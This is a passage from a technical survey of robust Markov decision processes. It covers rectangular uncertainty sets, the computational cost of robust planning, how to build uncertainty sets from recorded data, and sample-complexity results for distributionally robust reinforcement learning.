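Standard minimax theorems don't apply directly to the return, because it is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the transitions. One of Grand-Clément's proofs avoids this problem by applying such a theorem to one state at a time. This works because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is linear in each player's choice when the values of the next states are held fixed.

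An optimal robust policy is therefore also an optimal policy for one particular transition model, the least favourable one. A designer can safely find that model and solve it as an ordinary MDP only if that MDP has a single optimal policy. In the shared-budget example, the least favourable model puts half the budget on each risky action, which makes both worth 6.5. An ordinary solver might then return "always take the first action", which guarantees only 5.5.

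### What robust planning costs

One sweep of ordinary value iteration over $S$ states and $A$ actions takes time proportional to $AS^2$. The robust version adds the inner minimization. For sa-rectangular sets, Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) gave efficient methods, because each state-action pair can be solved as a small separate problem. S-rectangular sets are harder because each state requires solving a max-min problem over all its actions together. General-purpose optimization software can solve these problems, but in practice the time per sweep then grows like $A^3S^3$.

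Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, replace the max-min problem with a series of simpler problems. To find how low the adversary can push a state's value within its budget, their algorithm picks a target value and computes, separately for each action, the smallest change in probabilities that brings the action's value down to that target. If the changes together exceed the budget, the target is too low. If they don't, the adversary could go lower. The algorithm keeps halving the range of possible targets until it reaches the required precision.

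In the shared-budget example, lowering a risky action's value from 7.5 to a target $\beta$ uses $(7.5-\beta)/5$ of the L1 budget. The adversary has to bring every action down to the target, because otherwise the agent would switch to one that is still above it. Lowering both risky actions uses twice as much of the budget, and setting that total equal to 0.4 gives $\beta=6.5$. This equals the coin toss's guarantee, even though the calculation doesn't involve randomizing between actions.

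The time per sweep depends on how the set measures distance. The figures in this table leave out logarithmic factors for numerical precision.

| Distance that defines the s-rectangular set | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | $AS^2$ |
| Weighted L1 | $AS^2\log S$ |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | $AS^2\log A$ |
| Burg entropy (a related divergence) | $AS^2\log A$ |
| Weighted L2 | $AS^3$ |

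For weighted L1 sets, the best earlier method needed $AS^3\log S$. Ho and colleagues also timed complete runs of robust value iteration with $\gamma=0.99$ on randomly generated problems. With 100 states, 10 actions and an L1 set, their method took 23 seconds, the fastest of three commercial solvers took 1,081, and an earlier specialized algorithm took 379. With 10 states, the earlier algorithm was faster, taking 0.11 seconds to their method's 0.32. Their method's advantage over the commercial solvers was smaller for L2 sets. At 100 states, it took 161 seconds and the fastest solver took 834.

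These are large savings on small problems. A robot or a video game has far more than a hundred states, too many for any program to list. Some methods are faster still but less precise. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Derman and coauthors that takes almost the same time as ordinary planning. Its adversary may use "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to 1, which can make the policy too cautious. The method also works only for small uncertainty sets.

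Computation time also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. The number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so planning further ahead takes more sweeps. Ordinary MDPs avoid this problem because linear programming can solve them exactly. Rectangular robust MDPs have had a convex formulation since 2024, but it relies on exponentially large coefficients, and whether robust MDPs have a polynomial-time algorithm for every discount factor remains open.

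### How close rectangularity is to necessary

Researchers have proposed many other shapes of uncertainty set, some of which also make the robust problem easy to solve. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, ask which sets allow dynamic programming. They call a set s-tractable if its shape alone guarantees that the state-by-state equation for $v^\pi$ gives the correct worst-case return, whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. They prove that a closed convex set is s-tractable if and only if it is s-rectangular.

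The derivation of the robust Bellman equation above proves one direction. The other holds because the equation handles each state separately, which lets the adversary use any combination of state-wise choices. In effect, this replaces the set with its rectangular extension, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. If the original set is convex and lacks one of these combinations, some linear function is lower at the missing combination than anywhere in the set. With a discount factor of zero, the return is a linear function of the transition probabilities, so some choice of rewards makes the missing combination the worst case. The equation then gives a lower return than any model in the set can produce.

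In the example with states A and B, an agent that always gambles in B has an average return of $p/2$, which is 0 at worst. The state-by-state equation wrongly gives −0.5, which no single $p$ can produce, because it uses $p=1$ in A, for a return of 0, and $p=0$ in B, for a return of −1.

Grand-Clément proves a similar theorem about policies. For a closed convex uncertainty set with at least two states and two actions, every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is optimal from all starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular. The theorem doesn't assume dynamic programming, so designers who want such policies in general need s-rectangularity whatever algorithm they use.

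The theorems leave open two possible ways to handle a non-rectangular set. One is to use a method other than dynamic programming, and Grand-Clément and colleagues name gradient-based methods as a possible next step. The other is to use dynamic programming but restrict the rewards. They call a set weakly tractable if the equation is correct whenever the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on the next state.

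The main example is the factor model, also called r-rectangular. Suppose each stretch of road behaves like a known mixture of a dry surface and an icy one, and only the behaviour of the two surfaces is uncertain. In general, known weights $u_i(s,a)$ combine a few uncertain distributions $w_i$, which the adversary may choose independently of each other:

$$T(s'|s,a)=\sum_i u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

The same factors appear in many states, so the set is usually not rectangular. But if the rewards don't depend on the next state, the adversary's choice affects the return only through the values $v(s')$, which are the same whichever state the agent came from. The distribution $w_i$ with the lowest average value is then worst for every state at once.

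The two-state example from the previous section, with a reward of 1 for staying put, is a factor model with a single factor, because both states always share the same next-state distribution. Its reward depends on the next state, and the equation fails. It gives a return of 0, while a static adversary cannot push the return below about 4.99. If the reward were instead 1 for being in the first state, the adversary would always send the system to the second state, and both the equation and the static adversary would give a return of 1 when starting from the first.

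Weak tractability has a drawback. When the state-by-state equation is correct for a non-rectangular set, the worst-case return is the same as for its rectangular extension. Linking the states then doesn't make the worst case less severe, and Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that non-rectangularity "appears useless" in these models. A designer who links states to avoid excessive caution therefore needs a set for which the equation is wrong. Finding the worst case for such a set can be NP-hard even when the rewards are restricted, as in the network of towns, where the reward depends only on the current town.

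## Building the uncertainty set from data

Rectangularity determines how the adversary may combine its choices, but the designer must still decide how much freedom the adversary has for each state and action. Often the only evidence is a fixed batch of recorded transitions, each listing a state, the action taken and the state that followed. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) names medicine, agriculture and robotics as fields where further experiments can be too slow or expensive.

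The simplest nominal model uses the observed frequencies. If a vehicle braked 100 times on a wet road and skidded 8 times, the estimated probability of a skid is 8%, although the true probability could easily be 5% or 12%. Such sampling errors make some policies look better than they are and others worse, and an optimizer tends to pick one that looks better than it is. If a planner ignores these errors, the return of its chosen policy will therefore be lower on average than estimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, which Ou and Bi discuss.

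### Why covering the true model gives a guarantee

Let $T_0$ be the true transition model, $\hat\pi$ the policy that robust planning returns, and $\hat J$ its computed worst-case return over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains $T_0$, then

$$\hat J=\min_{T\in\mathcal{U}}J(\hat\pi,T)\;\le\;J(\hat\pi,T_0)$$

because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. So if the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's true expected return is at least $\hat J$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof does not use rectangularity, as Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, point out.

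The inequality holds for every policy at once, so a planner can use the same data to build the set and choose the policy without the optimizer's curse invalidating the guarantee. However, the guarantee may be too low to be useful. For example, a set of all possible models always contains the true one, but the guaranteed return may be no higher than that from receiving the worst reward at every step. Even a low guarantee can give the owner of a system a reason to collect more data or keep the existing policy.

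### The radius of an L1 set

Suppose the batch contains $n$ transitions from one state-action pair, with true next-state probabilities $p$ and observed frequencies $\hat p$. A bound by Weissman and colleagues (2003) limits the chance of a large L1 distance between the two when there are $S$ possible next states:

$$\Pr\big(\lVert\hat p-p\rVert_1\ge\rho\big)\;\le\;(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\rho^2/2}$$

Petrik and Russell give a short proof. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which $\hat p$ overstates the probability of any group of next states. There are $2^S-2$ groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $\rho/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\rho^2/2}$. Adding this up over the groups gives the bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$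 gives the radius:

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}$$

For 5 states and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 600\approx6.40$. The radius is about 0.36 with 100 samples and 0.036 with 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller.

In the earlier risky-action example, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent switched to the safe action, worth 6, once the radius $\rho$ exceeded 0.3. With three next states and 95% confidence, 100 samples give a radius of 0.309 and the risky action a worst-case value of 5.95, so the agent chooses the safe action. With the same frequencies in 110 samples, the worst-case value rises to 6.02 and the agent chooses the risky action.

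A whole MDP needs a set for every state-action pair, and the guarantee holds only if every set contains the true transition probabilities for its pair. If ten independent sets each had exactly a 95% chance of doing so, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one set fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the designer therefore replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/(SA)$ in the formula. With 100 samples per pair, the radius grows from 0.36 to 0.42 for 5 states and 2 actions, and to 0.52 for 1,000 pairs that each lead to one of five known states.

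The correction increases the radius only slightly because the number of pairs appears inside a logarithm. The number of next states has a much larger effect, because $2^S$ makes the radius grow like $\sqrt S$. With 100 samples and 285 possible next states, the radius for a single pair exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set excludes nothing. To keep the radius constant, the samples per pair must grow in proportion to $S$. The number of pairs also grows with $S$, so the total number of samples must grow roughly like $S^2$.

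### Other ways to measure distance

The L1 distance is one way to measure how close a model is to the nominal one. In the table, $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$ are the nominal and candidate probabilities of next state $i$, $w_i$ is its payoff, and $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the dual formula. Maximizing it over the single number $\lambda$ gives the lowest average payoff of any model in the set.

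| Set | Models it admits | Transitions never observed | Cost of the inner problem | Dual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $l_i\le p_i\le u_i$ | Yes, where $u_i>0$ | $S\log S$ | $\lambda+\sum_i\big[l_i(w_i-\lambda)_+-u_i(\lambda-w_i)_+\big]$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert p_i-\hat p_i\rvert\le\rho$ | Yes | $S\log S$ | $\sum_i\hat p_i\min(w_i,\lambda)-\rho(\lambda-\min_i w_i)$, with $\lambda\ge\min_i w_i$ |
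| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/\hat p_i)\le\rho$ | No | $S$ per search step | $-\lambda\ln\sum_i\hat p_i e^{-w_i/\lambda}-\lambda\rho$, with $\lambda>0$ |
| Chi-squared | $\sum_i(p_i-\hat p_i)^2/\hat p_i\le\rho$ | No | $S$ per search step | $\lambda-\sqrt{(1+\rho)\sum_i\hat p_i(\lambda-w_i)_+^2}$ |
| Wasserstein | Moving probability from $\hat p$ to $p$ costs at most $\rho$, at price $d_{ij}$ per unit from $i$ to $j$ | Yes, at a price | $S^2$ per search step | $\sum_i\hat p_i\min_j(w_j+\lambda d_{ij})-\lambda\rho$, with $\lambda\ge0$ |

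Each formula replaces a minimization over $S$ probabilities with a search over one number. Any permitted $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on the true worst-case value, so stopping the search early gives a conservative estimate.

Total variation is half the L1 distance, so it gives the same sets at half the radius. In the risky-action example, an L1 radius of 0.3 lowers the value to 6 by changing the probabilities to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. A chi-squared radius of 0.2 also lowers it to 6, but with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The L1 adversary shifts probability only to the worst outcome, while the chi-squared adversary also raises the middle one, because the chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes large relative increases in the probability of rare outcomes. As long as no probability reaches zero, the chi-squared worst case is the mean payoff minus $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations.

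Interval sets are easy to explain, but they bound each probability separately, so the adversary can push many probabilities to their bounds at once, even though such joint errors are much rarer than single ones. Ou and Bi criticise sets defined by linear inequalities more generally, because these sets can represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to overly cautious policies.

The treatment of unobserved transitions can matter more than the radius. Suppose the risky action could also cause a crash, never observed in the data, with a payoff of −100. A total variation set of radius 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.2 of probability from the best outcome to the crash, which lowers the value from 7.5 to −14.5. A KL or chi-squared set around the observed frequencies excludes the crash at every radius, because giving it any positive probability makes the distance infinite. Yet 100 trials without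 a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash probability of up to about 3%. If crashes are possible, these sets don't contain the true model, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

One remedy is to add a small count to every possible next state before calculating the frequencies. Another is to reverse the KL divergence to $\sum_i\hat p_i\ln(\hat p_i/p_i)$, the Burg entropy, which allows unobserved outcomes a total probability of up to $1-e^{-\rho}$. The resulting set contains the models that make the data nearly as likely as the best-fitting model does. According to Russel's *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Nilim and El Ghaoui had already proposed both likelihood regions and KL sets.

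A Wasserstein set handles the crash using a distance between states. It can let the adversary shift more probability to a position one metre from an observed one than to a position a hundred metres away. This is often more realistic than a total variation set, which treats both shifts the same, but the designer has to choose the distances.

### Credible sets and the percentile criterion

A Bayesian designer starts with a prior distribution over transition models and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If three possible next states occurred 3, 2 and 5 times and the prior treated all distributions over them as equally likely, their posterior mean probabilities are 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. Under this prior, a next state that never occurred would still have a positive posterior mean probability.

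A credible set contains a stated share of the posterior probability. Petrik and Russell build one by drawing many models from the posterior, measuring each one's L1 distance from the posterior mean, and choosing the smallest radius that covers a share $1-\delta/(SA)$ of them. The guarantee has the same form as before, but a 95% confidence set covers a fixed true model in 95% of possible datasets, whereas a 95% credible set covers 95% of the models, weighted by their plausibility given the prior and the one observed dataset. An informative prior can make the set much smaller, but a wrong prior can make the stated confidence wrong.

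With a posterior, the designer can also ask directly for a return that a policy achieves with high probability. This is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\big(J(\pi,\tilde T)\ge y\big)\ge1-\delta$$

Here $\tilde T$ is a model drawn from the posterior. With $\delta=0.05$, the criterion maximizes the return that a policy reaches or exceeds under 95% of models. With $\delta=0$ it becomes the worst-case objective, and with $\delta=0.5$ it maximizes the median return. The percentile is taken over models, using the policy's mean return under each one.

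Delage and Mannor showed that finding the best percentile value is NP-hard in general. A poster for *Beyond Confidence Regions* describes their second-order approximation as tractable and good, but without guarantees. Solving a robust MDP over a credible set is also tractable, and its worst-case return is a guaranteed lower bound on the best percentile value.

That bound can be loose. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an action leads to one of two good states with a reward of 0.25 each or to a bad state with a reward of −1. Their posterior mean probabilities are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. If $x$ is the probability of the bad state, the expected reward is $0.25-1.25x$, and $x$ is below 0.077 with 80% posterior probability. The 80% guarantee is therefore about 0.153 (the paper prints 0.17). An L1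 credible set at the same confidence needs a radius of 0.277, and the expected reward under its worst model is only about 0.02. The set has to be this wide because the split between the two good states is very uncertain, even though it doesn't affect the reward. The adversary can then use the whole radius to make the bad state more likely.

### Sets shaped by the value function

Covering the true model is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Let $\hat v$ be the robust values of the policy $\hat\pi$, and let $B_0$ be its ordinary Bellman operator under the true model. Suppose that in every state the worst case in the set gives an average payoff, calculated with $\hat v$, no higher than the true model does. Then $\hat v\le B_0\hat v$ in every state. Since raising the values that go into $B_0$ never lowers the values that come out, applying it repeatedly gives

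$$\hat v\;\le\;B_0\hat v\;\le\;B_0^2\hat v\;\le\;\dots$$

and this sequence converges to the policy's true values. The robust values are therefore a valid lower bound even if the true model lies outside the set. For each state-action pair, the set only has to include some distribution that is at least as bad as the true one for this particular $\hat v$. A confidence region achieves this for all value functions and all policies at once, which is more than the guarantee needs.

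In the risky-action example, the payoff has a standard deviation of about 3.35. If the three payoffs are fixed in advance, 100 trials give an approximate 95% lower limit of $7.5-1.645\times3.35/\sqrt{100}=6.95$ on the mean payoff, compared with 5.95 from the L1 set. With this limit, about 14 trials are enough to justify the risky action over the safe one, compared with 107 with the L1 set. The normal approximation is rough for as few as 14 trials, but the gap is large.

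Petrik and Russell show that if the designer knows only the order of the states' values, the factor $2^S-2$ in the bound shrinks to $S$. In inventory problems, for example, the designer may know that more stock is never worse than less. With 285 next states, 100 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the radius falls from just over 2 to about 0.42.

Usually the designer doesn't know $\hat v$ in advance, because it depends on the set, and the set is supposed to depend on it. Petrik and Russell handle this circularity with an algorithm called RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions":

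1. Start with a short list of candidate value functions.
2. For every state-action pair, use posterior samples to find which distributions are pessimistic enough for each candidate.
3. Build the smallest L1 set that includes at least one such distribution for every candidate.
4. Solve the resulting robust MDP. If its value function also passes the test, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

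The procedure may never stop, so the implementation switches to ordinary credible sets after 100 rounds. The procedure also needs the Bayesian interpretation, in which $\hat v$ is fixed given the data and only the true model is uncertain. Under the frequentist interpretation, $\hat v$ varies with the random dataset, and the published version of *Beyond Confidence Regions* says that RSVF does not work in that case.

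The first experiment tested a single backup with five next states worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Petrik and Russell drew true models from a uniform prior, simulated 200 datasets at each sample size, and used each method to compute a lower bound with 95% confidence. A calibrated bound would exceed the true value 5% of the time. The bounds from confidence and credible sets never exceeded it, so they were too cautious. RSVF's bound exceeded it 5% of the time and was closer to the true optimum. Planning with the mean model came closest, but provided no meaningful safety guarantee.

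RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the other sets in two full MDPs: RiverSwim, where an agent swims against a current, and a model of a growing animal population. All the robust methods, including RSVF, had violation rates of 0%, so some excess caution remained. This is partly because the union bound allows for the failure of every state-action pair separately, and partly because the sets are rectangular. Sets that couple states avoid the second problem.

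Lobo and colleagues run value iteration without building a set. They draw models from the posterior, calculate an action's average payoff under each, and use a low percentile of these payoffs in place of the inner minimum. If that percentile is $\delta/S$, the resulting values are lower bounds in all states simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also show that credible sets can be much larger than necessary. With plentiful data and a normal posterior, a 95% credible set extends at least 1.9 times as far in some direction as the set implied by their method when there are 5 states, and 6.7 times as far when there are 100.

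Each method's policy was trained on models from the posterior and tested on other models from the same posterior. The table shows the return that each policy reached or exceeded under 95% of the test models.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence set (Hoeffding) | 51.5 | 0.0 | −9,127 |
| L1 credible set | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Weighted L1 credible set | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
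| Percentile in each backup | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |

The confidence set did badly in all three problems, and in the inventory problem its policy earned nothing. Differences among the other methods are within the margin of error on RiverSwim but large in pest control. The weighted sets come from Behzadian and colleagues, who proved that the loss relative to the best percentile value depends on the set's span. The span is the gap between the highest and lowest average payoffs that the set allows for one action. Their method therefore gives more weight to errors in the probabilities of states with extreme values, which limits how far the adversary can shift those probabilities. Most of the gain in the inventory problem comes from this change in the set's shape.

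The test models come from the same posterior as the training models, so these results show which method makes the best use of a correct posterior. They provide little evidence about how the methods perform when the prior is wrong.

### Choosing the radius by validation

Because the theoretical radius is often too large, many designers tune it instead. They split the data in two, compute a robust policy from one part for each of several radii, estimate the policies' returns on the other part, and keep the best. The candidates should include a radius of zero, since comparing against it shows whether robustness helps.

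This usually gives a smaller set and a less cautious policy, but the set no longer has a stated chance of containing the true model. Picking the highest of ten noisy estimates also reintroduces the optimizer's curse. A third, unused part of the data can provide an estimate without this selection bias and a confidence limit for the chosen policy's return. That limit applies to only one policy, so it avoids the factor of $2^S$.

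The estimates can be poor because the recorded actions came from an earlier policy, and the data may contain little information about a new policy that acts differently. The chosen radius also depends on the scoring rule. A designer who averages the estimates over many random splits will tend to pick a smaller radius than one who looks at the worst tenth of the splits.

### What the data cannot show

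All these guarantees assume that the recorded next states came from the same transition probabilities that the policy will face. If the dynamics change after the data were collected, having more of the old data can make the uncertainty set less likely to include the new dynamics. Suppose the probability of a skid was 5% when the vehicle's data were recorded, and worn tyres later raise it to 10%. The L1 distance between the old and new dynamics is 0.1. With five next states, a set based on 100 old samples has a radius of 0.36 and can still include the new dynamics, but a set based on 10,000 has a radius of 0.036 and almost certainly excludes them.

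The designer needs a separate allowance for changes in the dynamics after the data were collected. If the new dynamics are within an L1 distance $\kappa$ of the old ones, enlarging the radius from $\rho$ to $\rho+\kappa$ restores the original confidence, by the triangle inequality. Collecting more data from the old dynamics shrinks $\rho$ but not $\kappa$. The designer also can't estimate $\kappa$ by holding out part of the old data, because that part comes from the same period. Records from several seasons or vehicles give some indication of how much the dynamics vary. Without them, the designer has to choose $\kappa$ from knowledge of the system.

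Some errors persist however much data is collected. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked ill, and the records omit how the patients looked, the drug can appear harmful. With more records, the frequencies converge to the wrong probabilities and the set shrinks around them. If nobody tried an action in a given state, there are no frequencies to use, so an L1 set must allow every distribution over next states, and a credible set depends entirely on the prior.

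## Distributional robustness and its cost in samples

An allowance for changed dynamics, like $\kappa$ in the previous section, does not shrink as data accumulate. Much recent theory therefore treats the radius of the uncertainty set as fixed and analyzes how many samples a learner needs to find the best robust policy. Researchers call this field distributionally robust reinforcement learning, a name that also has an older meaning.

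### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

In Xu and Mannor's older model, nature draws new transition probabilities at every step, independently across states. The designer knows only that the distribution they are drawn from lies in some set. The agent sees which states it reaches but never the transition probabilities.

Only the mean of that distribution then matters. Suppose that each time the vehicle brakes, the probability of a skid is equally likely to be 4% or 12%. If the agent never learns which applied, the result is the same as if the probability were always 8%. Grand-Clément proves that the model is equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains all the possible means. This set is always s-rectangular, so if it is also closed and convex, the earlier results on stationary policies and dynamic adversaries carry over.

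A designer might have ten estimates of the dynamics, one per winter, and allow every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\alpha$ of an equal mixture of them. The means of these distributions all lie within $\alpha$ of the average winter, so under the equivalence the uncertainty set is, oddly, no larger for ten very different winters than for ten identical ones with the same average.

The equivalence also depends on nature redrawing the uncertain parameters at every visit. In the earlier coin-toss example, let $p$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If nature redraws $p$ at every visit, every policy earns 2.37, as with $p=1/2$. If nature draws $p$ once and keeps it, a policy with memory can learn $p$ and earn 4.29 on average. This second case, called a multi-model MDP, is the NP-hard averaging problem mentioned earlier.

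In most recent learning theory, the uncertain distribution is the one over next states. The uncertainty set is one of those from the previous section, usually sa-rectangular, with a radius $\rho$ measured by total variation, chi-squared or KL divergence, so the problem is a robust MDP. The rest of this section uses "distributionally robust" in this sense.

### Robust learning from a simulator

The simplest setting for comparing robust and ordinary learning is a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. The learner draws $N$ next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, takes the observed frequencies as its nominal model, and solves the robust MDP built around that model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner succeeds if, from every state, its policy's worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

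Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a total number of samples of the order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error quadruples this number, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand.

The best upper bounds on the number of samples needed for robust learning used to grow with $S^2$, and the best lower bounds with $S$. The requirement for ordinary learning lay between them, so the bounds didn't show whether robust learning needed more samples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settled the question for total variation sets and narrowed the gap for chi-squared sets. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give tighter chi-squared bounds, which they credit to Shi and coauthors.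 The table shows both results as multiples of the ordinary requirement.

| Uncertainty set | Enough for every problem | Necessary for the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\dfrac{1-\gamma}{\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}$ | The same |
| Chi-squared | $1+\dfrac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}}{1-\gamma}$ | $1+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$ |

The total variation bounds hold for small enough $\varepsilon$, and the lower one also needs $\rho$ to stay a little below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. For an error of $\varepsilon=1$, the formulas give these numbers of samples per state-action pair:

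| Objective | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Chi-squared, necessary | 2,000,000 | 51,000,000 |
| Chi-squared, enough | 11,000,000 | 71,700,000 |

The constants are missing, so only the ratios are meaningful. At the larger radius, learning with a total variation set takes a fiftieth as much data as ordinary learning, and learning with a chi-squared set takes at least 51 times as much.

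Differences in how the two distances measure radius do not explain the contrast. A chi-squared set of radius $\rho$ always lies inside the total variation set of radius $\sqrt\rho/2$. The chi-squared set of radius 0.5 therefore lies inside a total variation set of radius 0.354, for which learning needs only about 1/35 of the data needed for the ordinary problem. Restricting the adversary to a smaller set can thus greatly increase the number of samples needed.

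### Why the shape of the set matters

A total variation adversary can send a fraction $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state from anywhere, which pulls the values of all states together. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values. Since no reward exceeds 1,

$$M\le 1+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)M+\rho m\big]$$

and since no reward is negative, $m\ge\gamma m$. Subtracting gives

$$M-m\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}$$

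With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 100 without an adversary, about 50 at $\rho=0.01$ and about 2 at $\rho=0.5$. When the next states differ so little in value, sampling errors in their probabilities have little effect on the estimated value. Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction in samples to this smaller range. They also point out that a total variation set has nearly the same shape wherever its centre lies, so an error in the nominal model causes an error of roughly the same size in the worst case.

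Chi-squared sets can magnify the same error. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability $q$ and is otherwise safe. The worst crash probability in a chi-squared set is

$$q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

With $q=0.001$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is about 0.023. A learner that draws 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of seeing no crashes. It then estimates both $q$ and the worst-case crash probability as 0, so an error of 0.001 in the nominal model becomes an error of 0.023 in the worst case. Under total variation, the worst-case crash probability is $q+\rho$, so the error would stay at 0.001.

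Shi and colleagues conclude that robustness under total variation requires almost no extra data. Their bounds are on the number of samples needed to find the best policy for a given uncertainty set. That policy may still be much too cautious for the environment the agent meets, and so earn a lower return there.

When a KL set has a large enough radius, the learner only has to discover which transitions are possible. Moving all the probability to an outcome with nominal probability $p$ takes a KL budget of $-\ln p$, so if the smallest positive transition probability is $p_{\min}=0.001$, a radius of about 6.9 lets the adversary pick any possible next state with certainty. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that learning in this case takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, regardless of $\varepsilon$. When the radius is below both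 $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, the sample requirement is the same as for ordinary learning. Between these extremes, the paper's upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ or $(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$, whichever is larger.

### Recorded data with gaps

Many learners have only a fixed batch of records. Shi and colleagues extend their upper bounds to this case by replacing $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair receives. The bounds stay the same if all pairs are equally common. If there are 1,000 pairs and the rarest accounts for one record in a million, the bounds grow a thousandfold, and they become infinite if some pair never occurs.

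An ordinary offline learner can do well with data on only the state-action pairs that a good policy visits, rather than on every pair. Robust learning also needs data on the pairs the policy would visit after the adversary had changed the transitions, and records from the nominal system may contain none of these. For example, a vehicle that has always stayed on the road has no records of driving on the verge, where a worst-case gust would put it.

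### When the agent never sees the worst case

An agent that learns online has the same difficulty, and more training does not help. Suppose each episode normally leads to a state with a reward of 10. The uncertainty set lets the adversary send the agent, with probability 0.1, to a room that the nominal dynamics never reach. The room has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 5 and one that gives nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

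The best policy presses the right button and guarantees $0.9\times10+0.1\times5=9.5$. The agent trains under the nominal dynamics, so it never enters the room and can't learn which button is right. Whatever its probability of pressing each button, it loses at least $0.1\times2.5=0.25$ under one of the two possible arrangements. This loss does not shrink with more episodes, so the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes. No algorithm can avoid it, because the two arrangements produce identical training data.

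The difficulty disappears if the adversary can always reach a state with a value of zero, such as a crash that ends the run without further reward. The adversary would then choose the crash over the room, and the guarantee would be 9 whichever button the agent prefers. More generally, the total variation formula in the previous section depends on unvisited states only through the lowest payoff. Once the designer knows that the lowest value is zero, the agent can learn everything else in the formula from states it visits.

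This assumption suits a robot that can fall over, but not a warehouse that keeps earning money even after its worst week. It makes the room irrelevant by adding a worse place to end up, but the agent still learns nothing about the room itself.

KL and chi-squared sets avoid this problem because they exclude models that give positive probability to transitions the nominal model rules out. The agent may still wait a long time to see a rare transition that the adversary would make common. *ORVIT* (2025) proves lower bounds for online learning with both kinds of set, and builds its hard KL example around the smallest positive transition probability under the optimal policy.

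### Average reward and shared budgets

Most of this theory assumes discounted rewards and a separate uncertainty budget for each action. According to the literature review in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), near-optimal bounds for methods that estimate a transition model also cover s-rectangular sets, where all actions in a state share one budget.

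For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a power network, the average reward per step may be a more suitable objective than the discounted total. Without discounting, a state the agent cannot leave can determine the entire long-run average. Theorists therefore often assume weak communication, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. The best long-run average is then the same from every starting state.

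An adversary can destroy this property by removing a transition, which takes a KL radius of $-\ln(1-p)$ if the transition has probability $p$. If the only way out of a region has a probability of 5%, a radius of about 0.051 is enough to trap the agent there. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) therefore limits the radius of KL sets so that every transition in the nominal model stays possible.

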